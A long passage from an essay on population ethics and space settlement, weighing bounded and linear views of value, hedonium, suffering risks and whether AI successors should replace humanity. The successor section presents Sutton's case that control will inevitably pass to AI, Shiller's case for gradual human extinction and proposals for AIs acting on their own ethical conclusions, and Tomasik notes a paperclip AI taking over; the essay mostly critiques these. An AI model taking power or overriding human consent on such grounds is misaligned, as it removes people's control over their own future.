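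The formula also implies that the best size for a civilisation depends on how much of what it creates is bad. If 1% is bad, the best size is about ten star systems, which gives a score of 0.82. If settlers fill every star at that rate, the good and the bad both come near their limits and almost cancel out. If one part in a million is bad, the best size is about a thousand systems. So on this view, a small civilisation can have a larger share of bad than one that fills the universe and still be good overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread settlement likely, and their verdict depends on it. Someone who counts good and bad separately should want settlers to stop early, or wait until they can eliminate almost all misery.

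Only the joint-counting view remains easy to satisfy. Even if 1% of a universe-wide civilisation is miserable, the good outweighs the bad by so much that the total is very close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing, but they have several objections to it besides the problem with stochastic dominance.

They call one of these problems "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly, its total value is zero. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises the total to 0.5, which makes the future mostly great. It is hard to believe that one star system could make such a difference to millions of galaxies, or that a future with a million galaxies of misery could be mostly great.

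Joint counting also has trouble with very bad futures. If there is a floor on how bad things can get, extra misery hardly counts near the floor. It could then be worth accepting a 50% chance of adding any amount of misery for a 50% chance of cancelling out the misery that already exists. If there is no floor, or a very low one, the view may favour extinction. When the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outweighs a near-certainty of the best.

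A variable-value view can avoid scale tipping, because one happy star system barely changes average welfare across millions of galaxies. But it becomes nearly linear unless it excludes everyone outside humanity's future. It may also imply that extinction is better if very bad futures are bad enough.

These objections count against the easygoing view but don't rule it out. Arrhenius proved that every ranking of populations violates some condition that seems obvious. Linear views can also be accused of fanaticism, because they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that ranking harder to believe than scale tipping can reasonably keep an upper limit on value.

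In his notes, MacAskill partly defends linear views on the grounds that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do. A person could think a gamble better in expectation and still think it wrong to risk everyone's life on it. That makes the view less dangerous in practice, but it still implies that we should hope someone else takes the gamble, or that it happens by accident. MacAskill concedes that it seems wrong to rate such a small chance of a grand future so highly in the first place.

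### How a single flaw could spoil a future

Another argument from Moorhouse and MacAskill can apply even to people who care little about scale. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women. Often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. People now keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the improvement in human lives.

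A rich and contented future could have flaws that are just as serious and even harder to see. Its inhabitants might own digital minds, adopt the wrong account of welfare, or ban whatever is most valuable because it seems unnatural. Their population might also be too small, and none of them would miss people who had never existed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much one flaw could reduce the value of a future by treating that value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of five factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is 0.9^4 × 0.05, or about 0.03.

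The mean value of a future in this model is also about 0.03, since each of the five factors averages 0.5 and 0.5^5 is 0.031. The median is about 0.009. In this example, the essay uses the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, and about 1.5% of futures reach half of that. Its formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64, and about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. By the essay's 1% standard, the model is therefore fussy under the formal definition but not quite under the looser one used in the example.

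The model illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it, because the result depends mostly on the model's assumptions. If value were the average of the same five factors rather than their product, about 62% of futures would be at least half as good as the future at the 99.99th percentile. Multiplication makes sense for some pairs of factors. On the total view, for example, a future's value is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. But multiplication also implies that a happy and free society of very similar people is worth almost nothing, which is less obvious.

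Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of someone who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression. That person's life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the best, even though only one thing is wrong. The example suggests that a serious flaw can spoil other goods, but it doesn't show that a low score on one factor reduces the total to near zero, because people with one serious problem often still have lives well worth living.

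The result also depends on assuming that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one hard question right will probably do better on the others. If all five factors always have the same value, and each still averages a half, the mean value of a future rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the share of futures that are mostly great rises from 0.6% to about 13%. If people also handle each issue fairly well, so that every factor falls between 0.8 and 1, most futures are mostly great. The model therefore supports pessimism only if one thinks civilisation's choices on these questions will be close to random.

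The model is too optimistic, though, because it leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. A product of positive numbers can't be negative. If one factor measures how people feel and can be anything from −1 to 1, then half of all futures are bad, and the mean falls from 0.03 to 0. Expansion would then multiply misery as much as happiness. Moorhouse told readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill don't consider negative futures unlikely or unimportant, but left them out to focus on making good futures better. That is a fair way to limit an essay, but it means that 0.03 doesn't estimate how good the future will be.

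### Wonderful worlds near zero

A score such as 0.00001 makes a future sound barren, which Moorhouse calls a "missing mood" in the essay's framing. A future with that score could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. Its score is low only because the best feasible future is so much better. If astronomers discovered another billion reachable galaxies, the score of common-sense utopia would fall on a linear view, even though nobody living there would be less happy.

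Scores from different moral views are hard to combine for the same reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to a linear view and two bounded ones. In their illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, so its average score is 0.53. Taking this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views.

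In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this meant that the best feasible future was a billion times better than it had seemed. If the gap always gets the same weight, everything else on the linear view must count for less, and saving a planet would count for a billionth of what it did before. It would be absurd to care less about a linear view because the universe turned out to be bigger.

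The choice of method can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the cautious plan wins easily, but only because on one of the bounded views the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Without that view, the ambitious plan wins by about 0.6 to 0.4. Another method compares views using particular goods or harms on which pairs of them seem to agree, and there the ambitious plan wins even with all three views included. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give linear views greater stakes in choices between good futures, though they don't insist on this.

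Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asked in 2014 whether our universe is instead too small for people who care about scale to bother with. Physicists had once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but Dai took the best estimate at the time to be about 10^120 operations. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) restates the argument, which depends on a hypothetical bargain.

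Suppose a woman is undecided between a linear and a bounded view, and doesn't yet know whether the universe has 10^22 usable stars or 10^40. On the linear view, 10^18 times as much is at stake in the larger universe. On the bounded view, the stakes are about the same in both. If each view had a negotiator, the two would quickly agree that the linear negotiator should give up all influence in the smaller universe in return for a bit more in the larger one. She then learns that she lives in the smaller universe. If she acts as the negotiators would have agreed, she should mostly stop worrying about galaxies going unused.

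MacAskill acknowledges a similar objection to giving linear views much weight in his notes. But it is unclear why a bargain that never took place should bind anyone, and Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject it. Someone who feels bound by it would also need to be sure which universe she is in. If dark energy is fading, as some recent measurements tentatively suggest, the reachable universe could be much larger than it now appears, and the same bargain would then put the linear side in charge.

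## Pure happiness, varied lives or machine successors

According to the experience account of welfare, the most valuable arrangement of matter to repeat everywhere would be hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. Baum and Owe (2022) note in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* that Bostrom once advocated turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium, while keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth.

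The argument for doing this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself.
2. Pleasure doesn't require a person, a life story or an outside world. A moment of it in a suitable device is enough.
3. One arrangement of matter produces more pleasure per unit of resource than any other.
4. A second copy of the same pleasure is worth as much as the first.
5. So the best use of the universe is to copy that arrangement everywhere.

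### Is pleasure enough?

The usual objection to the claim that only pleasure is good is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device he described in 1974 that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone who plugged in for life would float in a tank and feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do these things and not only feel as if we were doing them.

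Some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the lives we already have. If you learned that you had been in such a machine since birth, and that life outside would be duller, you might well prefer to stay. A blissful device has no earlier life to give up, so a fairer test is to choose for someone who doesn't exist yet. Suppose a couple could have a child who grows up happily among real people, or one who spends a slightly happier life in the machine, among simulated friends who feel nothing. If they choose the life among real people for the child's sake, they must think that something besides pleasure makes a life good.

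That isn't enough to defeat the case for hedonium. Suppose pleasure accounts for only a tenth of the value of a good life, and a block of hedonium yields a thousand times as much pleasure as a person living on the same resources. If goods simply add up, the hedonium is worth a hundred times as much as the person. To prefer the person, one has to think that pleasure loses most of its value without other things, such as knowledge or love, or that each further amount of the same pleasure adds less value.

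It's also unclear how much pleasure can exist without a person. Relief requires an earlier worry, and the satisfaction of finishing a novel requires having started one. Designers could give a device false memories of the worry and the novel, but that would mean building a small mind, which takes resources. The pleasure of a warm bath may need far fewer resources. Nobody knows which pleasures are the most intense or how complex a mind they require, so the most efficient producer of pleasure could be a lot like a person with a long life.

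Suppose the universe were filled with simple devices that each replay one blissful second. Many people would find this horribly monotonous, but only an outside observer could notice the monotony, because each device experiences its moment as if for the first time. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, can therefore dismiss the monotony. Someone who values variety for its own sake will say that the second device adds less value than the first, even though neither is aware of the repetition.

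Doubt about what is conscious is a bigger practical problem. We think that other people and animals have feelings because they behave in familiar ways and have brains like ours. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), extends this reasoning to machines. If artificial neurons can do the work of natural ones, a machine built from them could act just as we do, and we would have reason to accept that it had feelings too. There would be much less evidence that hedonium was conscious. It wouldn't do or say anything, and it would resemble a brain only as far as its designers thought necessary, so an observer might be unable to tell it from matter that feels nothing.

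Suppose there are ten designs, each with an independent 50% chance of feeling anything. Using only one leaves a 50% chance that nothing in the universe feels anything. Dividing the matter among all ten cuts this chance to about 0.1%. If the designs that work are equally efficient, the expected amount of pleasure is the same either way, so someone who only maximises expected pleasure has no reason to prefer the safer plan. Many people will take that as a reason to judge plans by more than expected pleasure.

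### Yudkowsky's case for complex values

A hedonist would welcome a universe of identical blissful seconds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, treats a very similar future as a disaster in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped in detail by human morality, including the standards people use to revise their moral views.

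To support this, he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind that cares about feelings, but not about what they refer to, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that values everything except experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

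He doesn't need the future to be full of humans and would welcome strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, but he doesn't expect such a future to come about by itself. Human boredom is a quirk of our evolution, and another mind might explore only while it expected to find something better. With a million years to live, it might spend a thousand sampling experiences and the rest repeating the best one.

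This part of the argument is strong because intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but there is no obvious reason why it should make the mind want friendship or novelty. People who expect any sufficiently clever civilisation to create something wonderful need to explain why it would try to.

The claim that the future would otherwise be worth almost nothing needs more support than the essay provides. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it relies on most of his earlier writing, which he assumes the reader knows. The boredom example illustrates the disagreement with hedonists but can't settle it, because it will persuade only people who already think that repetition adds little. Suppose a million different good experiences are worth one unit each. If repeats add nothing, replacing them with a million replays of one experience cuts the total value from a million units to one. If each repeat counts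 in full, the total stays the same.

Each example also involves a mind with the power to fill the universe with whatever it wants. If many kinds of mind shared the universe, one group's lack of boredom would spoil only that group's share. Yudkowsky also doesn't show that human values would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future could fall far short even if everyone alive today got most of what they want for themselves.

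### Should humans make way for something better?

If beings very unlike us could have good values and good lives, some of them might be better than us. Baum and Owe pose what they call the Difficult Question: if people could replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect, but all humans would die as a result, should they do it? They ask the same question about replacing all life on Earth, because someone with no special concern for humans might still object to losing every whale and forest.

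One reason to say yes is that it is good to make things better, and being human gives nobody extra moral worth. Baum and Owe find the arguments against favouring one species for its own sake "absolutely compelling". But human extinction seems an immense loss, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love. Baum and Owe favour a compromise that spares Earth.

Much of the difficulty lies in the phrase "every morally relevant respect". A mother who refuses to swap her child for a kinder and cleverer one may agree that the other child has those advantages, but think it matters that this child already exists and is hers. If such things are morally relevant, a newly created being can't be superior in every morally relevant respect, so the situation in the Difficult Question could never arise. If they aren't, the case against replacement is much weaker.

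People who discuss machine successors often conflate three claims: that the successors could have value, that they would have it by default, and that replacing humans without their consent would be acceptable. Shiller thinks humanity should bring about its own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can use Earth's resources, but his argument doesn't rely on the second or third claim. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

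His argument depends on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so while sacrificing comparatively little ourselves, even if this changes who those generations are. He defends it by comparing it with a principle many people already accept, that we shouldn't do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. As with the cheap energy policy that poisons people centuries later, the wrong must lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, not in making any particular person worse off. Shiller concludes that if we have a reason not to choose low welfare over normal welfare, we also have a reason to choose very high welfare over normal welfare.

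Shiller rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the last until nobody is left. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't say whether it is a duty.

Some critics say that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings as much of both as is good for them, and that it would be surprising if humans already had the ideal amount. Others would rather improve humans, but Shiller thinks that building new minds will probably be easier than improving human bodies, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. If humans matter because they add diversity, he says, a few small human communities would be enough.

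The case for extinction gets much weaker once successors can leave Earth. Shiller wants humans to make way because successors could use their resources better, which might be a serious consideration if everyone had to share one planet. But only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so successors would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. The argument would still support building successors, and perhaps giving them nearly everything else.

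People now alive may also lose more than Shiller allows. Many of them want grandchildren, or care about what becomes of their language or religion. Shiller points out that the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", in which lives like ours continue after we die. But people could create artificial offspring and still have children.

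### Christiano's test for a good successor

Shiller assumes that designers can give successors whatever character they like. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* considered AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary, explains that Christiano separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI might be a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer in ways that ought to concern us, and it might have preferences that it would be morally desirable to satisfy. An AI that wants only paperclips, and suffers terribly without them, is a moral patient, so we would have good reason not to torment it. But we would have little reason to give it a galaxy, because more paperclips wouldn't be morally desirable in themselves.

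Christiano thinks comparing AIs to our children is misleading. He prefers to compare them to powerful corporations, which often seem indifferent to people. But he also describes an unaligned AI that might be a good successor. People would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then check whether it was "nice", which mainly means whether it would hand control to a civilisation it had simulated itself rather than risk extinction. If it was, they would show it the real world and put it in charge. The reasoning is a version of the golden rule. Any civilisation might be the one in danger or the one in the simulation, so all of them could do better if the nice ones trusted each other.

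This makes it plausible that a good successor needn't be human or share our preferences in detail, but it is much less useful as a practical test. According to the commentary, a lot depends on the vague word "nice", the simulated civilisation might deceive its testers, and its people might really suffer. Christiano still prefers aligned AI, because people could then take their time before doing anything irreversible, and he regards a good unaligned successor as a plan B.

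### Would successors be good by default?

Some people expect AI successors to be good without any such test. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he believes superintelligent agents will be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests that people should view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and embrace it with courage and pride.

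In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he thinks succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single authority that can decide how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that control will pass to AI or to humans enhanced by AI.

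Patel accepts all of this, but he and Sutton agree that it doesn't show the result would be good. Sutton's optimism comes more from his view of cosmic history. Stars formed from dust, planets from stars and life on planets, and now living things are designing intelligent machines. He thinks people should be proud to begin this new stage. But a new stage could be bad, for example if the machines spent eternity torturing one another. Mautner made a similar mistake when he treated a tendency in nature as a goal.

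Sutton also says that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, since we would be very worried about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though they were human. He would give AI sound values, such as honesty, much as parents do with their children, without planning everything it will do. When Sutton asks whether everyone can agree on any values, Patel says he doubts it, but that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

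Daniel Faggella, another podcaster who has interviewed Sutton, discusses the need for a "worthy successor". The podcast description accompanying *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* presents such a successor as something people have to define and create. On this view, the arrival of a more intelligent being wouldn't be enough, because it might not be worthy.

Another optimist, Matthew Barnett, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that much of the pessimism about unaligned AI comes from a mistaken picture of it, as a machine that wants only paperclips or has alien or random preferences. He may be right, since today's language models learn from human writing and could pick up human concerns from it. But Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience. If it does, there is less reason to expect it to share those concerns, and Sutton's optimism is harder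 to justify.

An essay from Forethought argues that handing control to AIs that roughly mirror human values would be a mistake. It recommends AIs that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if these differ greatly from current practice. In an interview with Moorhouse, a supporter of this approach says that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

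Yudkowsky would ask what such an AI counts as a good moral argument, since he thinks the standards for improving on human morality exist only in human brains. He is worrying too much if any careful reasoner can discover moral truths and will act on them. Otherwise, the AI's conclusions will depend heavily on the standards it starts with, and people will have to get those right before they hand over control.

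### Replacement and consent

Even if successors would be better than us, that wouldn't justify replacing humans against their will. Shiller rejects forced replacement, and Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But Sutton also thinks that people who refuse will lose power to AI anyway, and it's hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable. He says that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or governments. That is largely true, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to lose the power they do have.

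*Safe AI and moral AI* distinguishes AI that follows the right ethical norms from AI that doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. If the right answer to the Difficult Question were yes, an AI might be both perfectly moral and extremely dangerous. The essay recommends that avoiding large-scale harm come first when the two aims conflict. A mistaken replacement would also be permanent, while thinking for another thousand years would put hardly any galaxies out of reach.

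Requiring consent would also probably prevent the replacement from ever being complete. Shiller's gradual extinction works only if every community on Earth eventually stops having children. If 99% of the world's roughly eight billion people agreed to stop and the rest refused, about 80 million people would still be having families. If their descendants also refused and grew in number by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in less than 500 years. The successors would therefore probably have to share the universe with people who had declined to make way for them.

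## Could expansion create more suffering than happiness?

Most arguments for expansion assume that the lives it creates would be good on the whole. Bostrom called this a modest assumption, and Moorhouse and MacAskill left out futures worse than extinction to concentrate on improving good ones. If the assumption is wrong, settling more galaxies only makes a bad future bigger. Derek Parfit asked in the last book he published in his lifetime whether the good in all of history will outweigh the bad. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive, though Parfit leaned towards yes.

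Pessimists sometimes mean that expansion would increase total suffering, and sometimes that it would create more suffering than happiness. Almost any settlement could increase total suffering, since a galaxy with a trillion happy people, one of whom has a toothache, contains more suffering than an empty galaxy. Whether that is a reason not to expand depends on how much happiness comes with the suffering, and on whether happiness can make up for suffering at all.

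### How decent people could multiply suffering

Brian Tomasik describes the main dangers in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011, last updated 2019). Settlers might spread wild animals by making planets habitable or seeding them with microbes. They might also recreate animals in software. Scientists could simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to learn what kinds of aliens exist, and if the simulated animals can feel, most of them would die painfully soon after birth. Military planners could simulate wars in enough detail that the simulated soldiers felt their wounds.

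Tomasik describes a stranger possibility, which he calls suffering subroutines. A large AI system might rely on many small programs that learn from reward and punishment. Some of these could work enough like the pain systems in our brains to suffer, and the owners might run enormous numbers of them without knowing or caring.

Decent people might also lose control of the expansion. Competition could favour settlers who gave up leisure and friendship to grow faster. An AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might take over. It would need science, mines and factories, so it might experiment on sentient creatures or use sentient robots as workers, even though it would have no wish to hurt anyone.

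Good intentions and intelligence may not be enough to prevent any of this. Tomasik points out that plenty of brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway. Future engineers could also make honest mistakes. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronic circuits are so much faster than nerves that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. If engineers took a week to notice that such a mind was in pain, it might already have suffered for what felt like centuries.

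Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He ignores happiness in this estimate, so an optimist could accept it and still favour expansion. One reason he doesn't put the figure higher is that settlers might relieve suffering they found elsewhere, on what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". But nobody has found any aliens, any that exist might feel nothing, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone.

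Tomasik also argues that rescues would probably be too small to matter, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Suppose settlers ended all animal suffering on Earth, then built a Dyson swarm to power computers. The swarm would catch about two billion times as much sunlight as Earth does, so total suffering would still rise unless the computing caused less than a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as nature does now. Software that feels nothing would meet that standard, but nobody knows how much useful computing can be done without feeling.

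### The case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more hopeful. They first imagine that people spread today's mixture of humans, farm animals and wild animals through space. In their model, the result is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule, but a thousandth under the second. The choice matters because small wild animals are so numerous, and nobody knows which rule is right.

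Their better argument concerns what future people, or whatever minds succeed them, will want. It goes roughly like this:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world as they wish.
2. Some of their wishes will concern how others fare.
3. Those wishes may match what we would want after careful reflection, or they may concern things that don't matter to us. They are unlikely to be the exact opposite of ours, because there are so many other things to want and few people want strangers to suffer.
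4. Minds that someone designs to be as happy or as miserable as possible would contain far more happiness or misery, for the same resources, than minds designed to do a job.
5. Deliberate happiness should therefore exceed deliberate suffering, and could also outweigh the suffering that agents cause by accident.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion looks good on a majority of welfarist views, though not an overwhelming one. They expect it to look bad only to people who give suffering considerably more weight than happiness.

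The argument is weakest where it compares deliberate effects with side effects. Factory farming causes suffering as a side effect, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably with lives not worth living. No industry of comparable size makes animals blissful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect factory farming to decline as substitutes get cheaper and concern for animals grows. But someone in 1920 who extrapolated from the previous century's moral progress would have failed to predict the rise of factory farming, and people may find it even harder to sympathise with digital workers than with chickens.

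People who doubt that life is worth spreading will mostly not spread it. Because of this selection effect, the civilisations that fill space will tend to be enthusiastic about creating more minds. If that enthusiasm is a mistake, their descendants may be too attached to it to notice, however long they reflect.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the universe may already contain a lot of suffering, which future agents could relieve. In a rough calculation, they assume that these agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would share after reflection as on the opposite goals. On that assumption, the agents relieve more suffering than they create. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and the other figures stay the same, the agents create more than they relieve. We have little evidence about which ratio is closer to the truth.

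People might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth. But if there is a one in a million chance that settlers would copy Earth's wildlife onto a million planets, the expected number of additional planets with Earth's wildlife is one. The expected suffering there would cancel the benefit of relieving all wild animal suffering on Earth.

### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap to make?

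The optimists' case depends heavily on how much happiness or suffering a given amount of energy can produce. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) uses the word "dolorium" for matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible, the opposite of hedonium. Shulman thinks that if a future civilisation made a significant amount of either, it would outweigh everything else in a hedonist's calculation, including all humans and animals.

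Shulman assumes by default that hedonium produces as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium produces pain. Evolution may have made animals' worst pains stronger than their best pleasures, but a designer of hedonium can make pleasure as intense as possible without also having to make it useful for survival and reproduction. If pleasure and pain require consciousness, memory or links to decision-making, they should require them equally.

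Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of its resources to make hedonium and 0.01% to make dolorium. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the value of the result is proportional to

0.01H − 0.0001wD.

When H = D, this is positive if w is below 100. If producing pain took a tenth of the resources that producing pleasure does, the limit would fall to 10. The shares can also be averages over possible futures, so a 1% chance that a civilisation uses 1% of its resources to produce suffering counts the same as a certainty that it uses 0.01%.

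This leaves out the other 98.99% of the resources. Shulman expects ordinary computing to involve orders of magnitude less pleasure or pain than hedonium or dolorium. That is plausible, but there would be a lot of ordinary computing. If it were on average a hundredth as painful as hedonium is pleasant, it would cancel nearly all the happiness even with w = 1. If it were a ten-thousandth as painful, it would do about as much harm as the dolorium. Tomasik's subroutines could therefore matter even if each suffered very little.

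A reader of Shulman's essay objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution connected pain to injury, and a machine needn't copy that connection. That seems right, but it removes only one reason to expect a difference.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that it is meaningful to ask whether pleasure or pain takes less energy. He suggests it may be like asking whether fear or pride does, when we would first need to know how much pride equals one unit of fear. Shulman proposes comparing pleasure and pain through people's choices, such as how much pleasure they would accept in return for a certain pain. But if two people choose differently, one may feel the pain more, or they may feel the same pain and disagree about how much it matters. Knutsson also points out that designing and building the hardware takes resources,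 and that dolorium might be easier to develop even if it used just as much energy once running.

In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding challenges the symmetry in another way. He suggests that we may mostly seek relief from unmet needs and desires, in which case no state is better than perfect contentment. Hedonium would then produce contentment at best, and no pleasure would be as good as the worst agony is bad.

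People who agree with Yudkowsky that value is complex may think that hedonium is worth very little because it lacks friendship, discovery and variety, while intense pain is terrible on its own. If they value hedonium at a two-hundredth of what a hedonist does, the expansion in the example is bad overall even if they give suffering no extra weight. They could still favour expansion if it also created enough rich and varied lives, but such lives would probably take more resources than simple bliss.

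### When happiness can't make up for suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Some supporters give suffering extra weight but accept that enough happiness can outweigh it. The utilitarian version of this view is called weak negative utilitarianism. Other supporters hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, or at least for extreme suffering such as torture.

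The table applies these views to the same example, assuming H = D and counting only hedonium and dolorium. One unit is the value of the happiness that 1% of resources produces.

| Weight on suffering | Value of expanding | Gain from eliminating the suffering | Gain from doubling the happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −9 | 10 | 1 |
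| No happiness can offset it | Worse than not going | More important than any gain in happiness | Can't justify going |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 1,000 should oppose this expansion but support one that spent less than 0.001% of its resources on suffering. On the strictest view, even a billionth of a percent would be too much, and expansion could be right only if it prevented worse suffering elsewhere.

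Unlike the strict view, giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough barely good lives could make up for any number of people in agony. If agony counts a thousand times as much, a thousand times as many barely good lives will still outweigh it. Many people think no number of mildly pleasant afternoons could make it acceptable to create a planet of torture victims, and only a view that rules out the trade altogether is fully consistent with that judgment.

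But if no amount of happiness can offset any suffering, a single stubbed toe would make a wonderful galaxy not worth creating. If the rule applies only to extreme suffering, there has to be a point at which slightly more pain suddenly outweighs any amount of joy. The rule also seems absurdly cautious about risk, since a trillion wonderful lives couldn't justify a one in a trillion chance of one extra case of torture. By the same reasoning, people on Earth should stop having children, since some of their descendants are bound to suffer terribly. Supporters can reply that every theory of population ethics has some implication that is hard to accept, but this one would make almost any future unacceptable.

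### Can the decision wait?

If we can't tell whether expansion would be good, we might leave the decision to wiser descendants. They could expand only if it looked good, whereas extinction would take away the choice. Philosophers call the benefit of keeping such a choice available "option value".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the value of leaving the decision to later people "small" in their summary and "fairly moderate" in their discussion. It exists only if later people would decide better than we would. They would need good values, a sound understanding of what expansion would involve, the will to give up its economic rewards, and enough coordination to stop anyone from launching a probe anyway. People that careful would probably expand in a fairly humane way, so they would seldom need to refrain. The indifferent or malicious agents who would do most of the harm wouldn't refrain.

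In an example with ten equally likely futures, careful people control five and careless agents control the other five. Expansion would have a value of 1 in four of the careful people's futures and −0.5 in the fifth, where they call it off. The careless agents expand in all five of theirs, with a value of −1 each time. The careful people's choice to call off expansion raises the average value from −0.15 to −0.10. If the careless agents also called off harmful expansion, the average would rise to 0.4. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to call off expansion is worth 0.07.

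Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, objects that the argument from option value is circular, because it assumes that humanity will use its power well, which is what pessimists doubt. Tomasik similarly expects that if people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would want to run more minds on it, some of which might suffer terribly. Anthis also points out that survival doesn't keep every option open, since self-copying probes would be hard to call back once they had spread.

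These objections apply to survival as a way of keeping the choice open, but they are less of a problem for postponing expansion, as Soryl and Sandberg propose for seeding. A civilisation that hasn't launched anything can still decide either way, and waiting puts very few galaxies out of its reach. The delay is useful only if people learn something from it and can stop the impatient from leaving early.

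### Attempts at an overall estimate

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, tries to weigh all the arguments together. He lists six for thinking expansion would be good, six for thinking it would be bad, and eleven that could go either way. Many are different interpretations of the same history. For example, humanity has reduced violence and poverty, but it has also built factory farms. Minds that can suffer may be able to protect themselves, as most adult humans can to some extent, or they may be powerless, like farm animals.

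Anthis then gives each argument a subjective weight and combines the weights in several ways, sometimes using other people's estimates. Roughly three in ten of the resulting totals are strongly negative, four in ten slightly negative and three in ten slightly positive. Hardly any are strongly positive. These proportions describe how often different calculations gave each answer, so they don't mean there is a 70% chance of a bad future. He warns readers to take them with "golf balls of salt". But they do show that a thoughtful person can go through the arguments without finding the strongly positive value that Bostrom's case for preventing extinction requires.

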